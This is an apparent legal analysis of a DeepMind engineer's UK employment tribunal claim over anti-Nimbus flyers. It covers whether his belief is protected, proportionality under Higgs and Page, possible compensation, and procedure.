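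Academics have long criticised the line between belief and opinion. Bolton quotes Gwyneth Pitt's complaint that, after *McClintock*, the law can protect a sincere belief based on nothing at all, but not an opinion based on logic and information. Keith Patten similarly objects that, because scientists hold all their conclusions provisionally, a strict reading of *Grainger* would exclude every belief that rests on science. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) noted that the judgment left this question partly open. If the critics are right, the engineer would have a stronger claim if he told the tribunal that nothing could ever change his mind.

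The EAT's *Miller* ruling partly answers them. It confirms that research can inform a protected belief, and that a belief does not lose protection because its holder might later abandon it. Naomi Waltham-Smith and James Murray, whom Bolton also discusses, suggest that the real difference is whether the view is a guide to how its holder should live. That reading fits *Grainger* better than a test of stubbornness, and it helps the engineer's case because his belief is about what people ought to do.

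Bolton also objects to *Miller* itself, arguing that Miller pleaded a minimal version of his beliefs and that the university made a mistake by accepting it. Bolton thinks a full account of Miller's views on the "Zionist movement" would have brought them much closer to the antisemitic beliefs that courts have refused to protect. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, called the 2024 decision "ludicrous" and wanted Parliament to intervene. Jewish News' *Miller wins appeal, not the argument* mostly blames the university, calling it "incredibly foolish" for not challenging Miller's account of his beliefs.

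The EAT answered that the university had told the tribunal on the first day that it did not dispute what Miller said he believed, and that none of the university's witnesses claimed to have acted on anything else. This deals with the appeal, but not with Bolton's wider worry that claimants can draft their beliefs to fit the tests. A better answer is that such drafting also limits what is protected. Miller's pleaded belief did not mention students, so his remarks about them were not protected and he lost half of two awards. Protecting a belief also does not mean approving of it, because an employer can still restrict how someone expresses a protected belief if it has good enough reasons.

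### How widely should he define it?

The engineer faces the same drafting choice. The table compares four ways to word his belief. Only the first appears in the published accounts of his claim.

| Belief | Would it qualify? | How closely do the flyers match it? |
|---|---|---|
| No one should be complicit in war crimes | Almost certainly | Loosely, since they state no general principle |
| People should not knowingly contribute their work to armies that commit war crimes, and should speak out if their employer does | Probably, if he can prove he held it in 2025 | Closely |
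| Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, and people ought to oppose it | Possibly, though a tribunal might call it an opinion about a current war | Closely, on the genocide |
| Google is complicit in genocide in Gaza | Probably not, because it is mainly a claim of fact | Almost word for word |

The Lloyds case shows why the first version is risky. The tribunal accepted that the women's religious beliefs about opposing oppression and racism were protected, but found that their posts did not express those beliefs, as Herrington Carmichael explains. If a call to divest from companies operating in Palestine did not express opposition to oppression, Google can argue that a flyer about military AI did not express opposition to complicity in war crimes.

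The engineer has a reasonable reply, because his flyers also asked colleagues whether their pay was worth it. That question doesn't help his whistleblowing claim, but it only makes sense if his colleagues share some responsibility for what Google sells, which is very nearly the belief he relies on.

The second version in the table would serve him best. Like Mr Nicholson's belief, it includes a moral duty that applies to his own life, and it explains why he wrote to colleagues instead of simply resigning. He would have to show that he really held this belief at the time, since a tribunal may be suspicious of a belief that matches his conduct so closely.

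The engineer can rely on more than one belief. Sohail and Khalid relied on several, some in the alternative, and he could do the same, though he would need the tribunal's permission if his claim form mentions only the general belief. But pleading a belief about Israel would allow Google to question him at length about Israel. In *Miller*, the cross-examination covered whether Israel should be dismantled and whether there should be a single state. A belief about war crimes in general keeps the case further from those subjects.

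Defining the belief as opposition to complicity in *any* war crimes would not entirely keep particular conflicts out of the case. Google knows what happened to the University of Bristol, and will probably test the engineer's description of his belief. Its barrister may ask what he said about crimes by Hamas, or about Google's work for other armies. Silence would not prove that he is insincere, because people often campaign on the issue closest to them, and he is of Palestinian heritage. But it would help Google argue that his real belief was about one country.

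His emails about the AI pledge could help him here, because the pledge applied to every customer and his campaign to restore it is evidence that he objected to more than Google's work for Israel. The emails do not express the belief itself, though, since someone can oppose AI weapons even when armies use them lawfully.

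## Could Google restrict how he expressed the belief?

Even if the tribunal accepts that the engineer's belief is protected, Google may have been entitled to object to the way he expressed it. Google says it does not punish employees for views they express within its policies, IBTimes UK reports. But a company's policies cannot override the Equality Act, so the tribunal would have to decide for itself whether the flyers were objectionable and whether ending his job was proportionate.

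### Direct discrimination and its neighbours

Under section 13 of the Act, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic. The tribunal looks for the reason in the minds of the managers who acted. In *Page v NHS Trust Development Authority* (2021), in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill distinguished this reason from a motive, which is irrelevant. If managers got rid of the engineer because of his belief, Google could not defend itself by showing that their only motive was to have a calmer office.

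The belief only has to have significantly influenced the dismissal, not been the main reason for it, so the engineer would find discrimination easier to prove than automatically unfair dismissal. The Supreme Court's December 2026 ruling on whistleblowers does not affect this claim, because the Equality Act covers dismissal directly.

Indirect discrimination, under section 19, concerns rules that apply to everyone but put people with a particular characteristic at a disadvantage. A ban on the word "genocide" in internal messages might be an example, because it would mostly affect people who share the engineer's belief. An employer can defend such a rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The claimant must first show, not just assert, that the rule disadvantages the group. Mr Page's representative told the employment tribunal to assume that many Christians shared a particular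 view of homosexuality, and Underhill did not think that was enough.

Harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or offensive environment for them. The engineer might allege harassment if managers were abusive about his views at the meetings, but the published accounts describe only discrimination because of his belief.

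With narrow exceptions, an employer cannot justify direct discrimination. Taken literally, this rule would stop an employer from disciplining anyone for expressing a protected belief, even by shouting it at colleagues. Judges have avoided that result by relying on human rights law.

### Human rights in a claim against a private company

The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than private companies, so the engineer cannot ask an employment tribunal to rule that Google breached his Convention rights. But the Human Rights Act 1998 requires tribunals to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, and the Court of Appeal accepted in *X v Y* (2004) that this duty applies in unfair dismissal claims against private employers.

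Article 9 of the Convention gives everyone an absolute right to hold a belief, but only a qualified right to manifest it. A state may limit manifestation if the limit is based in law and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, such as protecting other people's rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, with similar qualifications, whether or not the speaker holds a philosophical belief.

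Article 10 gives the most weight to political speech, and a flyer about arming a foreign military is political. In *Husain v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), the High Court cited a recent Court of Appeal judgment for that principle and added that speech does not lose protection just because its tone is abrasive. This protection helps the engineer when the tribunal weighs his rights against Google's, but for an Equality Act claim he still has to connect the flyers to a protected belief.

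### Does a leaflet manifest a belief?

The least helpful precedent for him is the case of Pat Arrowsmith, a British pacifist. In 1973 she handed out leaflets near an army base, encouraging soldiers who might be sent to Northern Ireland not to serve there. A court sent her to prison for inciting disaffection. She complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the European Court.

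In *Arrowsmith v United Kingdom* (1978) the Commission accepted that pacifism is a belief within Article 9, and that declaring pacifist ideas in public could manifest it. But it held that Arrowsmith's leaflets did not express pacifism, even if pacifism had inspired them, because they were about British policy in Northern Ireland. A soldier who approved of other wars could have agreed with the leaflets. The Commission also found that her conviction was a justified restriction on her right to free expression under Article 10.

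The European Court set out the modern test in *Eweida v United Kingdom* (2013). Nadia Eweida, a British Airways check-in worker, wanted to wear a small cross with her uniform. The court upheld her complaint that British law had not properly protected her right to do so. In the passage that *Page* quotes, it required a "sufficiently close and direct nexus" between the act and the belief. The believer does not have to show that the belief made the act a duty, though some earlier decisions had suggested otherwise. Acts that "do not directly express the belief concerned" remain outside Article 9, and the court cited *Arrowsmith* for that point.

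Google would say that the engineer is in Arrowsmith's position. He believes that no one should be complicit in war crimes, but his flyers were about one company and one conflict. Someone with no general view on complicity could have written them out of sympathy for Palestinians.

The engineer's answer depends on how he defines his belief. Mr Page, whose case concerned television interviews about adoption by same-sex couples, relied both on Christianity and on a narrower belief that every child should have a mother and a father. The Court of Appeal let stand a finding that the interviews were not closely enough linked to Christianity, even though his faith motivated them. The court saw some force in the argument that he was obviously manifesting the narrower belief. Underhill doubted that Mr Page could raise this argument so late, but did not have to decide the point because the action against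 him was justified either way. The engineer therefore has another reason to plead, from the start, the more specific version of his belief, which concerns contributing *work* to armies that commit war crimes.

Kristie Higgs, the claimant in the case that now governs this area, pleaded as one of her beliefs that she should speak out publicly when people promoted ideas contrary to the Bible. If the engineer can prove that he believed in 2025 that people should speak out when their employer helps an army commit crimes, the flyers would express that belief much more directly than Arrowsmith's leaflets expressed pacifism.

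The answer might be different for his other messages. A forum post explaining why engineers share responsibility for military uses of their work would clearly manifest his belief, but an email inviting colleagues to join a union probably would not.

### The school worker's Facebook posts

Mrs Higgs worked at a secondary school in Gloucestershire, where she supervised pupils removed from class and arranged work experience. In October 2018 she attacked government plans for relationships education on her personal Facebook account, which was in her maiden name and did not mention the school. She copied most of the text from elsewhere but added a headline claiming that "they" were brainwashing children, and asked readers to sign a petition. She also shared American posts that accused schools of forcing a "perverted vision" of gender on pupils and the "LGBT crowd" of promoting mental illness.

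After one parent complained, the school suspended Higgs, and a panel of governors dismissed her for gross misconduct in January 2019. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2023) records that the governors called the language of her posts "inflammatory and quite extreme" but accepted that nobody had raised concerns about her work. The head teacher admitted in evidence that the original complaint did not distinguish the manner of the posts from their content. He also said he would not have considered disciplinary action over posts applauding same-sex marriage.

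The employment tribunal accepted that her beliefs were protected but dismissed her claim. It concluded that the school had acted because readers of her posts might think she was hostile to gay and transgender people, which she denied, rather than because of her actual beliefs. The EAT allowed her appeal. It held that the posts were closely connected with her beliefs, so the tribunal should have asked whether the school's response to them was justified. It sent the case back for a new decision, but Mrs Higgs appealed again because she thought she had already done enough to win.

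In February 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled in her favour in *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School*. Employment Cases Update's *Higgs v Farmor's School [2025] EWCA Civ 109* reproduces Underhill's conclusions. An employer discriminates directly if it dismisses someone merely because it, or a third party whose good opinion it wants, dislikes a protected belief the employee expressed. If it dismisses them because of something objectionable in how they expressed the belief, the dismissal is lawful "if, but only if," the employer shows that it was a proportionate response.

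The tribunal judges objectively whether the expression was objectionable, so Google could not settle the point by showing that the flyers broke a policy. In a short concurring judgment, Lady Justice Falk preferred the word "inappropriate" to "objectionable". Leonhardt and Webber (2025) also find it clearer in *Justifying the unjustifiable*.

Applied to the engineer, the rule gives these results, assuming that his belief is protected and that Google dismissed him:

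| What Google acted on | Is the dismissal direct discrimination? |
|---|---|
| His belief, or the fact that he expressed it | Yes |
| Colleagues' dislike of his belief | Yes |
| The wording of the flyers or the way he distributed them, where dismissal was proportionate | No |
| The wording or the distribution, where a milder response would have been enough | Yes |
| Only the flyers, which the tribunal finds did not manifest his belief | No, however harsh the dismissal was |

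The belief claim differs most from the whistleblowing claim in the fourth row. After *Kong*, an employer can defeat a claim of automatically unfair dismissal by showing that it genuinely acted on the employee's conduct, even if it overreacted. In a belief claim, an employer that overreacts to a manifestation of the belief is liable.

Leonhardt and Webber describe Underhill's two reasons why a judge could allow a justification that the Equality Act does not mention. The first is that courts have a duty to interpret the Act compatibly with the Convention. The second is that Parliament cannot have meant employers to tolerate everything an employee does to manifest a belief. Since judges had read "belief" to include its manifestation, they could also exclude manifestations that are objectively inappropriate.

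One objection to this rule is that Parliament deliberately allowed employers to justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination. The school, as the employer, raised a different objection. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Higgs (Respondent) v Farmor's School (Appellant)*, it asked the justices to consider whether an employer that acts on an objectionable feature of someone's expression is really acting "because of" the belief just because it cannot justify its response. The justices refused permission to appeal on 4 June 2025. A refusal does not endorse the reasoning in *Higgs*, but the decision binds the tribunal that hears the engineer's claim.

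### Why dismissing her was disproportionate

The employer has to prove that its response was proportionate, as Ifeka, in *Manifestation of belief*, explains. The EAT had listed nine considerations that are likely to matter at work, and the Court of Appeal approved them:

1. what the employee said
2. the tone
3. how extensive the manifestation was
4. who the employee thought the audience would be
5. how far it intruded on other people's rights, and whether that affected the employer's business
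6. whether the employee made clear that the views were personal, or whether people might attribute them to the employer and think less of it
7. whether the employee had power over the people whose rights were affected
8. the nature of the business, especially any effect on vulnerable clients
9. whether the employer chose the least intrusive measure open to it

The list is only a guide. Underhill doubted that Mrs Higgs had expressed herself objectionably enough to justify any sanction, but he did not need to decide that because dismissal was "unquestionably" disproportionate. The posts used offensive language, but most of it was other people's, and she had told the school that she did not agree with all of the wording. Only the complainant was known to have connected her with the school, so the threat to its reputation was speculative. Nobody had complained about her work in six years, and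 nothing suggested that she treated gay or transgender pupils differently. If parents had become worried, the school could have reassured them with a statement.

The governors had also held it against her that she showed little insight into what she had done. Underhill thought it harsh to treat employees' conduct as more serious because they would not apologise for a deeply held belief. But he accepted that this may be different where an employer needs to be confident that the employee will not do the same thing again with worse results.

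### The NHS director who lost

Richard Page was a non-executive director of an NHS trust that provided mental health services in Kent. He was also a magistrate, and in 2014 the Lord Chief Justice reprimanded him over an adoption case involving a same-sex couple. After Page spoke to the press about it, the trust's chair asked him to warn the trust before any further media coverage, but took no disciplinary action. Page kept giving interviews without telling the trust. In March 2016, after losing his post as a magistrate, he said on *Good Morning Britain* that homosexual activity was wrong.

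The NHS body responsible for such appointments suspended him, and later concluded that he should not serve as a director. He lost his discrimination claim at every stage. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had used measured language and had good reason to publicly discuss his removal as a magistrate. It upheld the decision against him for three main reasons. First, his remarks went well beyond adoption. Second, they created a specific risk, which he did not dispute on appeal, that gay people with mental illness would avoid the trust's services. Third, nobody could work out a compromise with him because he would neither acknowledge the problem nor reliably tell the trust about interviews.

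Underhill stressed that the justification did not rest on offence to the public or on a general fear for the trust's reputation. To rely on *Page*, Google therefore needs to show real harm to its work or staff, not just embarrassment from the flyers. Google may benefit more from the reasoning about compromise, because the engineer reportedly kept leafleting after human resources met him.

### Google's rules on internal speech

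Google once had a reputation for letting its staff argue about almost anything, but it has tightened its rules. Its 2019 community guidelines discouraged heated political arguments that disrupt the working day. In April 2024, after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that the company was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. An employer can usually have rules like these, particularly if it applies them to all sides.

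Sofia Liguori's experience at DeepMind shows how such a rule may work in practice. According to Breese, a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting in 2025, so she began posting links to news articles. She says Google deleted links that contained the word "genocide" as "aggressive language".

Her account suggests that the rule can restrict content as well as tone. A link to a sober news report about a genocide allegation is not aggressive just because the report uses the word "genocide". If Google's managers treated every use of the word as a breach, the engineer can argue that they objected to his belief rather than to how he expressed it. Google could answer that many of its staff find the accusation distressing, and that it would also delete posts calling the other side terrorists. Its moderation records should show whether it has deleted such posts.

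The tribunal could test Google's explanation by asking what managers would have done if an employee had left leaflets around the same offices praising Google for helping Israel defend itself. If they would have quietly thrown the leaflets away or left them there, Google's position would resemble that of Mrs Higgs's head teacher. If they would have called the employee to the same meetings and dismissed them for continuing, it would be much easier to believe that Google objected to the leafleting itself.

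Liguori's case also helps Google somewhat, because she kept her job after expressing a very similar belief in equally strong terms. She had written to her immediate team that the company was complicit in an "ongoing genocide".

### The flyers themselves

Google's best argument would be about where the engineer expressed himself. The Court of Appeal relied on the fact that Mrs Higgs had not brought her views into school, but the engineer did bring his into the office. People have less choice about seeing a message left in their workplace than about reading a Facebook post. Colleagues who had never worked on a military project arrived to find a message suggesting that they were taking money for genocide.

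Google could also rely on three EAT decisions, cited in Page, in which employers were entitled to act on the inappropriate way employees had promoted their Christian faith at work. Political leaflets can be unwelcome in a similar way. But one of those claimants, Ms Wasteney, was a senior NHS manager who had pressed her religion on a junior colleague. The engineer had no such power over his readers, who could throw a flyer away without talking to him.

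The engineer would do better to concentrate on what he wrote. The reported wording contains no slur, no threat and no insult to any named person or group. It is much milder than the posts about a "perverted vision", which did not justify dismissing Mrs Higgs. "Genocide" is a grave accusation, but he was accusing armed forces of it, and a UN commission reached the same conclusion about Israel on 16 September 2025. "Military AI" might be harder to defend if Google supplied only general cloud tools, because an employer has a stronger objection to a false statement about its business than to a harsh opinion. Unlike Mrs Higgs, he apparently cannot say that the words were somebody else's.

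His choice of audience also helps him. He gave the flyers to people inside the company, where they posed little immediate threat to its reputation. Leonhardt and Webber note that speech about an employer's business is more likely to damage its reputation than other speech, and his flyers were entirely about Google's business. But no one could have mistaken them for the company's own view. DeepMind's researchers are not vulnerable in the way psychiatric patients are, and Google would find it difficult to claim that engineers should not hear an argument about how their work is used.

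The reports do not show how many flyers he left or whether they stopped anyone from working. A few sheets in a kitchen would be a minor nuisance, but repeatedly covering every desk could reasonably lead to discipline, even if each sheet was politely worded. The number matters more here than in the whistleblowing claims because it affects proportionality.

### Colleagues who objected

No published account mentions a complaint from a colleague. If there were complaints, Google would have to distinguish between people who disliked the engineer's belief and people whose rights he had infringed.

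The engineer's solicitors, Leigh Day, recently won a case involving the first kind of objection, for an employee whom Manchester City Council had unfairly dismissed. According to the firm, she was a disabled equality specialist whose colleagues had objected to her gender-critical beliefs. The engineer hardly needs the ruling, because *Higgs* already prevents an employer from relying on other people's dislike of a belief. But it shows that an employer who removes someone because of colleagues' discomfort can lose an unfair dismissal claim. The ruling would help him less if Google's staff had complained about finding accusations on their desks rather than about his opinions.

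Jewish and Israeli employees might have had a different kind of complaint. An employer can be liable if one employee harasses another because of religion, ethnicity or nationality, so Google was entitled to take such a complaint seriously. Some Israeli staff may have served in the army that the flyers accused, or had children serving in it at the time. They could reasonably have felt that the engineer was accusing their families of genocide.

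That would probably not be enough for a harassment claim. The tribunal must consider how the person felt and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have the effect complained of. The reported wording does not mention Jews or Israelis, and criticising an army does not by itself show hostility to a people. The answer might change if the engineer had targeted particular desks, or if other flyers, whose wording nobody has published, blamed a national or religious group. Google could show that the flyers affected colleagues without proving harassment, but it would need more than evidence that some of them were upset.

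The interests of Palestinian staff also mattered, and the engineer was of Palestinian heritage. Someone with relatives in Gaza could find it humiliating that company rules classed the word "genocide" as aggressive. If a ban on the word put Palestinian employees at a particular disadvantage, they might have a claim for indirect race discrimination unless Google could justify the rule. Google could argue that it needed one rule to protect everybody from abuse during a bitter conflict. That argument would be more convincing if the rule still gave staff some way to discuss the subject.

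### Could Google have done less?

Google would probably find dismissal the hardest thing to justify. It could have removed the flyers, told the engineer in writing to stop leafleting, and said where he could raise the subject instead. If he ignored that, it could have given him a formal warning and then a final one. The employment tribunal in the Lloyds Bank case thought even final written warnings went too far for messages about Palestine.

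Whether Google tried something milder first depends on what happened at the disputed meetings. *Page* would help Google if human resources clearly told him he could keep arguing his case but must stop leaving flyers, and he refused. Dismissal would then look less like an overreaction, because Google had tried a compromise. Google could also use Underhill's comment about insight, since an employer has fewer options when an employee promises to carry on. The tribunal would still ask why Google went from a conversation to dismissal without a formal warning, if that is what happened.

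A restriction as wide as the one Foxglove describes would count against Google, because it would have covered polite emails as well as flyers. Google could hardly say it objected only to his manner, because the restriction would have left him no acceptable way to express the belief at work. A later dismissal for defying the restriction would be difficult to separate from the belief itself.

The meetings could also support a separate claim, which matters if the tribunal finds that he resigned. Ifeka notes that Underhill thought Mrs Higgs's school was entitled to look into the complaint, but questioned whether a disciplinary investigation or a suspension was necessary. On that approach, Google could properly ask an employee about flyers in the office. If it then told him not to mention the war, he could claim that the instruction was discriminatory even if he later resigned.

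## What could he win, and how long could it take?

The engineer's award would depend largely on which claim succeeded, because the law caps compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal but not for a whistleblowing dismissal or discrimination. No published account gives the sum he is seeking. Even if he won, the employment tribunal would have no power to order Google to restore its weapons pledge or leave Project Nimbus.

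### What each claim pays

| Successful claim | Lost earnings | Injury to feelings | Could the tribunal order Google to take him back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | Up to £118,223 or a year's pay, whichever is lower | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowing dismissal | No cap | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowing detriment (the meetings) | No cap, but only losses that the treatment caused | Yes | No |
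| Belief discrimination | No cap | Yes | No |

An unfair dismissal award has two parts. The basic award depends on age, length of service and weekly pay, which is capped at £719. Its maximum was £21,570 for dismissals from 6 April 2025 (Chapman, 2025, *New employment tribunal rates and limits in force from 6 April 2025*). The compensatory award covers financial losses such as salary, pension and shares. Section 124 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* caps this award, except in whistleblowing dismissals.

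*The Employment Rights (Increase of Limits) Order 2026* raised the cap to £123,543 and the weekly limit to £751, but kept the old figures for dismissals that took effect before 6 April 2026. The engineer's dismissal therefore falls under the 2025 limits.

The House of Lords held in *Dunnachie* (2004) that unfair dismissal awards do not compensate for distress. Awards for discrimination and whistleblowing detriment do, and tribunals set the amount for distress using three bands that rise each April. Withers' *Increases in tribunal awards for employment tribunal claims in the UK* (2024) gives a middle band of £11,700 to £35,200 for that year. The middle band was £12,100 to £36,400 for claims filed in the year from 6 April 2025.

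### A worked example

Suppose an engineer aged 30 earned £150,000 a year, had worked at Google for three full years, and took twelve months to find another job at the same salary. Suppose also that the tribunal valued any injury to feelings at £20,000. His basic award would be three weeks' pay at £719 a week, or £2,157.

| | Ordinary unfair dismissal only | Whistleblowing dismissal | Unfair dismissal and discrimination |
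|---|---|---|---|
| Basic award | £2,157 | £2,157 | £2,157 |
| Lost earnings | £118,223 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Injury to feelings | None | None | £20,000 |
| **Total** | **£120,380** | **£152,157** | **£172,157** |

If he won only the discrimination claim, he would receive £170,000, because the basic award belongs to unfair dismissal.

The example uses gross pay to keep the arithmetic simple. A tribunal would start from take-home pay, which is about £91,000 on that salary, and then add an amount for the tax due on the part of the award above £30,000. The result could be above or below the cap, depending on his other income in the year Google paid the award.

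A discrimination award also carries interest, normally at 8% a year. Interest on compensation for injury to feelings runs from the date of the discrimination, and interest on lost earnings runs from halfway between that date and the date of the calculation. If the tribunal calculated the award three years after the dismissal, interest would add £4,800 to the £20,000 for injury to feelings and £18,000 to the £150,000 for lost earnings.

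Winning several claims would not let him recover the same lost earnings more than once. Section 126 of the 1996 Act bars a tribunal from compensating the same loss under both unfair dismissal and discrimination law. If he won both claims, the tribunal would normally award the lost earnings under discrimination law, where the cap does not apply. If a single meeting was both a whistleblowing detriment and discriminatory, the tribunal would also have to avoid compensating him twice for the same distress.

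If the tribunal found that he had freely resigned, an award for the meetings alone might be only a few thousand pounds.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolishes the cap on the compensatory award, but the change comes too late for him. It applies only where the employment ends on or after 1 January 2027, according to an employment law update on Mondaq. An engineer who lost the same job on that date could recover the full £150,000 through an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

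### Reductions and increases

The totals above assume the tribunal makes no adjustments. The next table applies invented percentages to the lost earnings, leaving out the basic award and injury to feelings. Each row shows what remains after that step.

| Step | Ordinary unfair dismissal | Whistleblowing dismissal | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | £150,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
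| 30% chance that Google would have fairly dismissed him anyway | £105,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| 10% increase for ignoring the Acas code | £115,500 | £115,500 | £115,500 |
| 25% reduction for his own conduct | £86,625 | £86,625 | Rarely made |
| 10% reduction for disclosing in bad faith | Does not apply | £77,962.50 | Does not apply |

Section 124 applies the cap after all the reductions, so the cap has no effect in this example. If the cap came first, the same percentages would leave him with about £68,000 for ordinary unfair dismissal instead of £86,625.

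The reduction for a possible fair dismissal is named after *Polkey* (1987). Google might argue that he would have kept leafleting until it had fair grounds to dismiss him. The tribunal would have to estimate how likely that was and explain its figure, which the Bristol tribunal failed to do properly in David Miller's case.

Under the Acas code of practice on disciplinary procedures, an employer should investigate, put the allegations in writing, hold a meeting and offer an appeal. A tribunal can raise an award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the code. If Google ran no disciplinary process, the engineer would ask for the full 25%. Google would answer that it saw no need for one because it thought he had resigned.

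The tribunal can reduce his award for his own conduct only if that conduct was blameworthy and contributed to the dismissal. Ignoring a reasonable instruction about leaflets could qualify. The tribunal should not reduce his award just because he made a protected disclosure, even if it annoyed his managers.

The reduction for bad faith is also limited to 25% and applies only to whistleblowing awards. Under *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), whistleblowers lack good faith if their main purpose was an ulterior one, such as pursuing a grudge. Google might argue that he mainly wanted to recruit for a union. That argument seems weak if he wanted the union to campaign against the same contracts.

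The two sides may argue more about the size of the loss than about any of these percentages. A dismissed employee must take reasonable steps to find work, and Google could say that a DeepMind engineer should have found a job in much less than a year. He might answer that he could reasonably refuse to work for another military supplier, or that employers were wary of someone who had sued Google. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Chagger v Abbey National* (2009) that a claimant can recover losses caused by that kind of stigma.

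### Could he get his job back?

If he won either kind of unfair dismissal claim, he could ask for reinstatement in his old job or re-engagement in a comparable one. The tribunal would consider whether this was practicable and whether he had contributed to his dismissal. Google would probably argue that trust had broken down, and he may not want to return to a company he felt had made him betray his own people.

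An order to take him back would still give him leverage. If Google refused to comply, it would normally owe him an additional award of 26 to 52 weeks' pay, which is £19,526 to £39,052 at the 2026 weekly limit. The limit could be higher by the date Google should have taken him back, and that later limit would apply.

If Google defied an order to take him back, section 124 would also allow the total to exceed the £118,223 cap where necessary to cover the back pay the tribunal had ordered. Three years' back pay on a salary of £150,000 would be £450,000, minus whatever he had earned elsewhere. Even an ordinary unfair dismissal could therefore cost Google far more than the cap.

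Interim relief would have helped him much sooner. An employee who alleges a whistleblowing dismissal can ask for an urgent hearing, where the judge assesses whether the claim is "likely" to succeed. In *Taplin v Shippam* (1978) the EAT interpreted this as a "pretty good chance", which is a stricter test than more likely than not. If the employee passes that test and the employer will not take him back, the tribunal can order the employer to keep paying him until the final decision. He does not have to return the money if he loses.

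He had to apply for interim relief within seven days after his employment ended. The deadline was 7 October 2025 if it ended on 30 September, or 7 November if it ended on 31 October. No report suggests that he applied. An application might well have failed, because it is disputed whether he resigned and so much depends on evidence about motive. Interim relief is not available for discrimination claims.

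### How often do such claims succeed?

The latest official bulletin, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (September 2026), gives no success rates for whistleblowing or belief claims. The Ministry of Justice has also suspended its compensation figures while it combines data from two case management systems.

For the year to March 2024, the last with a full set of awards, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2024) counted 650 awards for unfair dismissal, with an average of £14,000 and a maximum of £179,000. It did not publish whistleblowing awards separately. The compensation cap was then £105,707, so the claimant who received £179,000 presumably won on an exempt ground, such as whistleblowing or health and safety.

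The median award for religion or belief discrimination was £8,500, the average £10,750 and the highest £20,000, according to MFMac (2025). These official figures are not a reliable guide even to the year they cover, because they left out every case on the newer system. In the summer of 2023, a tribunal awarded Maya Forstater more than £100,000, including interest, for belief discrimination, but the figures evidently did not count her award in this category.

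The engineer cannot estimate his own award from these averages. Someone on £25,000 a year who finds work within three months has lost about £6,000, however badly the employer behaved. The figures also exclude confidential settlements, and employers may be more willing to settle the strongest claims. A published success rate would also exclude these settlements, and would combine claims prepared by specialist solicitors with claims no lawyer had seen.

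### From claim form to judgment

Google had 28 days to respond after the tribunal sent it the claim, so it has probably filed a defence, unless the tribunal was slow to send the claim or extended the deadline. A judge then normally holds a private preliminary hearing to set a timetable and settle a list of issues. The list here should identify each alleged disclosure by date and recipient, the law the engineer thought someone was breaking, each detriment, and the exact wording of his belief. The parties can ask to change the list later, but a tribunal will usually decide only the issues on it.

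Either side could ask for a separate, public preliminary hearing on whether his belief is protected. That could shorten the case if he lost the point, but it could also add years. Forstater's tribunal ruled in December 2019 that her belief was not protected, the EAT reversed that ruling in June 2021, and she won her main claim only in July 2022. If Google accepts that opposition to complicity in war crimes is a protected belief, both sides would avoid that delay.

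The tribunal is less likely to decide early whether his messages were protected disclosures. To do so, it would have to hear him explain what he knew and believed, then hear much of the same evidence again at the final hearing. Google could instead ask the judge to strike out an argument with no reasonable prospect of success, or to make the engineer pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with an argument that has little reasonable prospect. Judges are cautious about striking out whistleblowing and discrimination claims because they depend so heavily on disputed facts.

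Next, the parties exchange documents and written witness statements. At the final hearing, each side's barrister questions the other side's witnesses. Tribunals often decide first who won and leave compensation to a later hearing, which gives the parties another chance to agree a figure. Each side normally pays its own legal costs, whatever the result.

The engineer and Google can settle at any point, either through Acas or by a written agreement on which he has taken independent advice. About 68% of the conciliation cases that Acas received in January to March 2025 never became tribunal claims, but that figure can't be used to estimate his chances of settling, because he has already filed a claim. If they settle, the tribunal probably won't rule on any of the legal questions. That might disappoint Foxglove, but whether to accept a settlement is his decision.

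The losing side has 42 days to appeal, normally from the date the tribunal sends its written reasons. In 2025/26 the EAT dismissed 47% of the appeals that reached a full hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. That figure excludes appeals rejected at an initial check, so it doesn't show how often appeals succeed overall.

### Can he stay anonymous?

The engineer has easily stayed anonymous so far because claim forms are not public and the first hearings are usually private. But tribunals publish lists of upcoming hearings, and anyone can attend a public one, including a preliminary hearing on his belief.

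The tribunal can replace his name with initials in its lists and judgments, and can restrict what journalists report. The judge must balance his rights, particularly to privacy and safety, against open justice and the press's freedom to report. Embarrassment alone does not justify anonymity. In *A v Burke and Hare* (2021), the EAT upheld a refusal to anonymise a former stripper who was claiming holiday pay and feared the stigma of being identified.

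He would have a better chance of getting the order with specific evidence, such as threats against other named Google protesters, a medical report, or a real danger to relatives abroad. A general worry about future employers would probably fail, since most claimants could say the same. Journalists could also oppose the order or ask the tribunal to lift it later.

At least one claimant against Google appears under initials, in the 2021 Employment Tribunal case *MZ v Google UK Ltd and others*. The official listing does not explain why. An anonymity order would not stop the DeepMind engineer's former colleagues from recognising him, because many of them must already know who left the flyers.

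### How long would it take?

The tribunals are receiving far more claims than they can handle. HMCTS (2026), the courts and tribunals service, recorded 79,336 open cases in July 2026, up from 50,495 a year earlier. Both figures count a group of linked claims as one case. Between April and June the tribunals received 14,000 individual claims and closed 6,100.

Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* reports that by April 2026 the average case took 59.6 weeks from filing to closure. The insurer ARAG calculated this average from official data covering all kinds of claim. Many claims close early because the parties settle or the claimant withdraws, so a contested whistleblowing case is likely to take much longer.

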